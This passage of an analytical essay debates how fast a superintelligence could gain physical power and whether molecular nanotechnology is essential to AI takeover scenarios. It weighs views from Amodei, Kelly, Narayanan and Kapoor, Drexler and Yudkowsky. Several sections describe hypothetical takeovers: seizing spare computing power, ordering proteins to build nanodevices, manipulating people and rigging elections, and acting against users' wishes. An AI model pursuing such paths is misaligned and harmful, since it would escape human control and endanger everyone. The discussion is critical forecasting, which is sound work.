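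Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around many of the constraints over time, for example by inventing experiments that no longer need live animals. A reader quoted in the LessWrong forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be, but Amodei's forecast requires only that finding and building the shortcuts takes years.

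Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, is much more sceptical about speed. In *Thinkism*, on The Technium, he attacks a story in which a new superintelligence takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and solves protein folding a few hours later. It then orders proteins from several laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers the parts of a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly calls the mistake behind this story "thinkism", the belief that intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

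One step of that story has largely come true, since AI can now predict the shapes of most proteins and design new ones, but a nanodevice did not follow within two days, as it does in the story. This supports Kelly only modestly, because the programs were specialised tools and not a superintelligence looking for the next step. His collider example also fits problems where the theory is missing better than it fits engineering problems like nanotechnology, where scientists already know the basic laws.

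Kelly's argument doesn't support his conclusion that readers can "relax" because the singularity won't arrive in their lifetimes. He accepts that a superintelligence would speed up science, and progress that takes ten years instead of two days would still happen within most readers' lifetimes.

### Would it have to wait for people?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world through ordinary businesses and institutions. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. Narayanan's slides give an example of slow adoption: 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

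A later guide from the authors' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains that AI has its effects when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Many of the limits on its power therefore lie in the organisations and rules around it, and would remain even if it learned to improve itself. The guide also says that many limits should be external, so its argument is partly advice and will describe the future well only if people follow it.

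*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that a technology isn't normal just because its effects are gradual at first. The objection is fair, because exponential growth also looks gradual early on. We can also infer little from slow adoption about an AI that acts against its users' wishes, since it wouldn't have to wait for a company to find a use for it.

Molecular nanotechnology matters more to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than to Amodei's. An AI with a nanofactory would need no customers, building permits, suppliers or construction workers, so most of the external limits on it would disappear. Without one, it would have to work through people and existing industry, at least at first. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore much easier to accept if neither fast nanotechnology nor an equally fast substitute is achievable.

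In *The slow road to digital matter*, Jones writes that nanotechnology has to link superintelligence with control over the physical world if Kurzweil's predictions are to come true. He is right about those predictions, because nobody can rebuild a body molecule by molecule without some very precise way of handling molecules. But an AI could also change the physical world by giving instructions to people who have tools, as governments and companies do every day. It could become extremely powerful this way and still be unable to turn a rock into a computer.

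### Drexler's superintelligence has no ruler

Drexler strongly believes in molecular nanotechnology, but he does not expect a single AI to rule the world with it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) described superintelligence as a growing collection of services. AI can take over AI developers' tasks one at a time, such as designing networks and choosing training settings, and progress speeds up as it does. This is a form of recursive improvement, but no single agent is rewriting itself to become more powerful.

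Drexler argues that a system can be superintelligent without pursuing goals in the world. His example is a translation program. Knowing chemistry would help it translate a chemistry textbook well, and understanding people would help it translate a novel. A perfect translator might know nearly everything, yet it would only turn one text into another.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an article in his newsletter AI Prospects, he writes that "intelligence is a resource, not an entity". He doesn't deny that people will also build agents, such as self-driving cars, which already have to plan and act. But he sees agents as products with limited tasks, budgets and deadlines. He expects leaders to ask a superintelligent planner for several options and make the decision themselves, because they won't want to give up their power.

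If Drexler is right, a superintelligence would lack the third part of godlike power. His longer report, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that an agent able to rewrite itself extensively would probably appear in a world that already has superintelligent capabilities, so its opponents would have comparable tools. In the talk, Drexler pointed out that taking over the world includes overthrowing the government of China, probably at the first attempt, without knowing what surveillance or AI China has. He thought an intelligent system would see that this was a bad plan.

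Drexler still has enormous hopes for technology. He imagined a future in which billionaires compete to build starships, while poor families in rural Africa have spacecraft that can only reach orbit. These families would seem almost godlike to people today, but they would have no power over their neighbours.

A weak point in his argument is that a balance between many AI services depends on nobody getting far ahead, while the hourly doubling in his own calculations could turn a lead of a few days into an overwhelming one. Drexler said in 2018 that stability would require people to prepare the right security systems beforehand, and that he worried most about instability, including war and people misusing AI. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, which is sympathetic to him, notes that he leaves open when people would still want agents and how economic power would become concentrated.

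He has not given up on nanotechnology either. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* (2024), he argues that AI's success in protein engineering has reopened the path to it. He calls the physical principles straightforward but the chain of developments long, with several generations of materials and devices after proteins. He expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to determine how fast progress goes. He agrees closely with Yudkowsky and Soares on this point, though they draw a very different conclusion about who would end up in control.

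### Which belief comes first?

Believing in an all-powerful AI doesn't require believing in molecular nanotechnology, or the reverse. Drexler believes in the nanotechnology but not in such an AI. *For FAI*, a LessWrong post from about 2013, takes almost the opposite position. (FAI means "friendly AI", an AI that is safe for people.) Its author, who had worked in materials science, doubted that nanotechnology of Drexler's kind was practical, but was "fully convinced" that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth by manipulating people, rigging elections and outplanning its opponents.

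Someone who accepts the calculations in *Nanosystems* learns that technology could go much further, and may then take the danger from a superintelligence that invents quickly more seriously. Views about intelligence can also affect expectations about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares expect nanotechnology to come quickly because they regard the remaining work as mostly a problem that thinking can solve. Someone with less faith in thinking could accept every calculation in *Nanosystems* and still expect the machines to take a century.

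Both beliefs may also come from the same assumption, that a sufficiently intelligent mind can soon do almost anything physics permits. Someone who assumes this will probably expect nanotechnology, cures for ageing and Dyson spheres, and ruling out one of these will hardly change their view of how powerful a superintelligence would be.

Yudkowsky's history fits this explanation fairly well, because he could drop nanotechnology from his main scenario without changing his conclusion. But people often keep a belief after giving up the reason that first persuaded them, so his later writing cannot prove what convinced him at the start.

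We could learn more from a survey that asked people how powerful they would expect a superintelligence to be if molecular nanotechnology were impossible. Asking only whether they believe in both would not be enough, because the answers would probably be correlated whichever belief came first. Individual forecasts are less useful. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, one researcher guesses that advanced nanotechnology has a 1 to 2 percent chance of arriving by 2040 even without transformative AI. ("EA" stands for effective altruist, a member of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible.) That guess deliberately sets aside the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

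### Does the example hurt the argument?

The critic Émile Torres cited "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss the danger from AI, and used the words "patently ridiculous". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had a similar reaction to the phrase, finding that such talk made the subject feel unreal, but he thought that technologies that feel unreal may still arrive.

Some people who worry about AI have long wanted to drop the nanobot example. *For FAI* says its author was nervous about showing colleagues anything that jumped from a smart computer to nanobots, and admits that such a jump would once have made the whole subject look like science fiction. The post also objects that extra details make a story more vivid but less probable, so an AI takeover that uses nanobots can't be more likely than an AI takeover by any means.

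Old predictions add to the problem. One commenter on the post had turned 27 in 1986, when Drexler's *Engines of Creation* was published, and belonged to a generation that Drexler had suggested might see medicine overtake ageing. The commenter was about to turn 54 and had not noticed this happening.

Others in the field have become careful about discussing nanotechnology. Amodei says he avoids a "sci-fi" tone because it makes people take claims less seriously, whether or not the technology is possible. Drexler joked in 2018 that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that now it was the other way round. His AI Prospects article, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, opens with a note that readers can largely set nanotechnology aside for now, because other physical technologies that AI makes possible are enough for most of his argument.

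Ridicule of diamondoid bacteria doesn't refute the general claim that a superintelligence would find some overwhelming technology. One reply to *For FAI* made this point, saying that nanotechnology was only one of a dozen such possibilities. An idea can also sound absurd and be correct. But the critics' reaction is partly reasonable. Most people can't check claims about superintelligence, so if writers are careless about chemistry, which experts can check, readers have some reason to trust them less about superintelligence too. That should lower confidence in the writers more than confidence in the general claim.

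Yudkowsky mostly switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made readers worry about the lack of known reactions for building diamond. The physicist titotal, who had reviewed those reactions, thought the new phrase was worse because it describes ordinary bacteria equally well and nobody could look the idea up. Kokotajlo then suggested "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", which titotal much preferred because it would convey Yudkowsky's beliefs accurately without misleading scientific terms.

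### What would count against the claim?

Kokotajlo's phrase is less misleading but harder to test. A chemist can ask whether a diamond tool would release its carbon atoms, but nobody can simulate a "nanofactory-like thing". If the claim becomes vaguer still, such as "some technology or other", it could be true even if every example anyone gives fails, but people can predict very little from it.

Failures should still count for something. Suppose someone begins with no idea what share of proposed world-changing technologies would work, so that every share from none to all seems equally likely. After *n* proposals have failed and none has succeeded, the chance that the next one works is

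1 / (*n* + 2)

The chance that a given possibility works starts at one half, then falls to one third after one failure and one seventh after five. With a dozen untested possibilities, there would still be a good chance that something works, but much less than before the failures. This applies only to proposals that have really failed, not to those that have only been ridiculed, and nobody has shown that molecular nanotechnology is impossible.

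Defenders of the general claim often compare a superintelligence to a chess grandmaster. A beginner can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can safely predict who will win. The beginner knows this because grandmasters have beaten beginners many times, and because the game starts from a position in which a win is possible. A grandmaster left with only a king can't win. The comparison therefore assumes that the physical world offers a quick way to win, which is one of the main questions.

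Epoch AI suggests a way to test such claims without predicting what a superintelligence would think of. The method is to define one technology precisely, then estimate how long it would take to build with an AI that people can describe, such as a billion copies that each match the best human experts. If these copies could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter minds could too. Otherwise, anyone who believes a superintelligence could do it that quickly has to explain what the smarter minds would do differently.

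Experiments could also help. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need little testing, while the researcher who gave the 1 to 2 percent estimate thinks there would probably be a long period of development with clear warning signs. If AI can replace most laboratory work with thought, models should need fewer experiments to make a new reaction work on a surface as they improve. Laboratories could start counting those experiments now. A steady fall wouldn't prove that a superintelligence could build a nanofactory in a month, but if the number stopped falling while the models kept getting smarter, that would be evidence for Kelly and Amodei.
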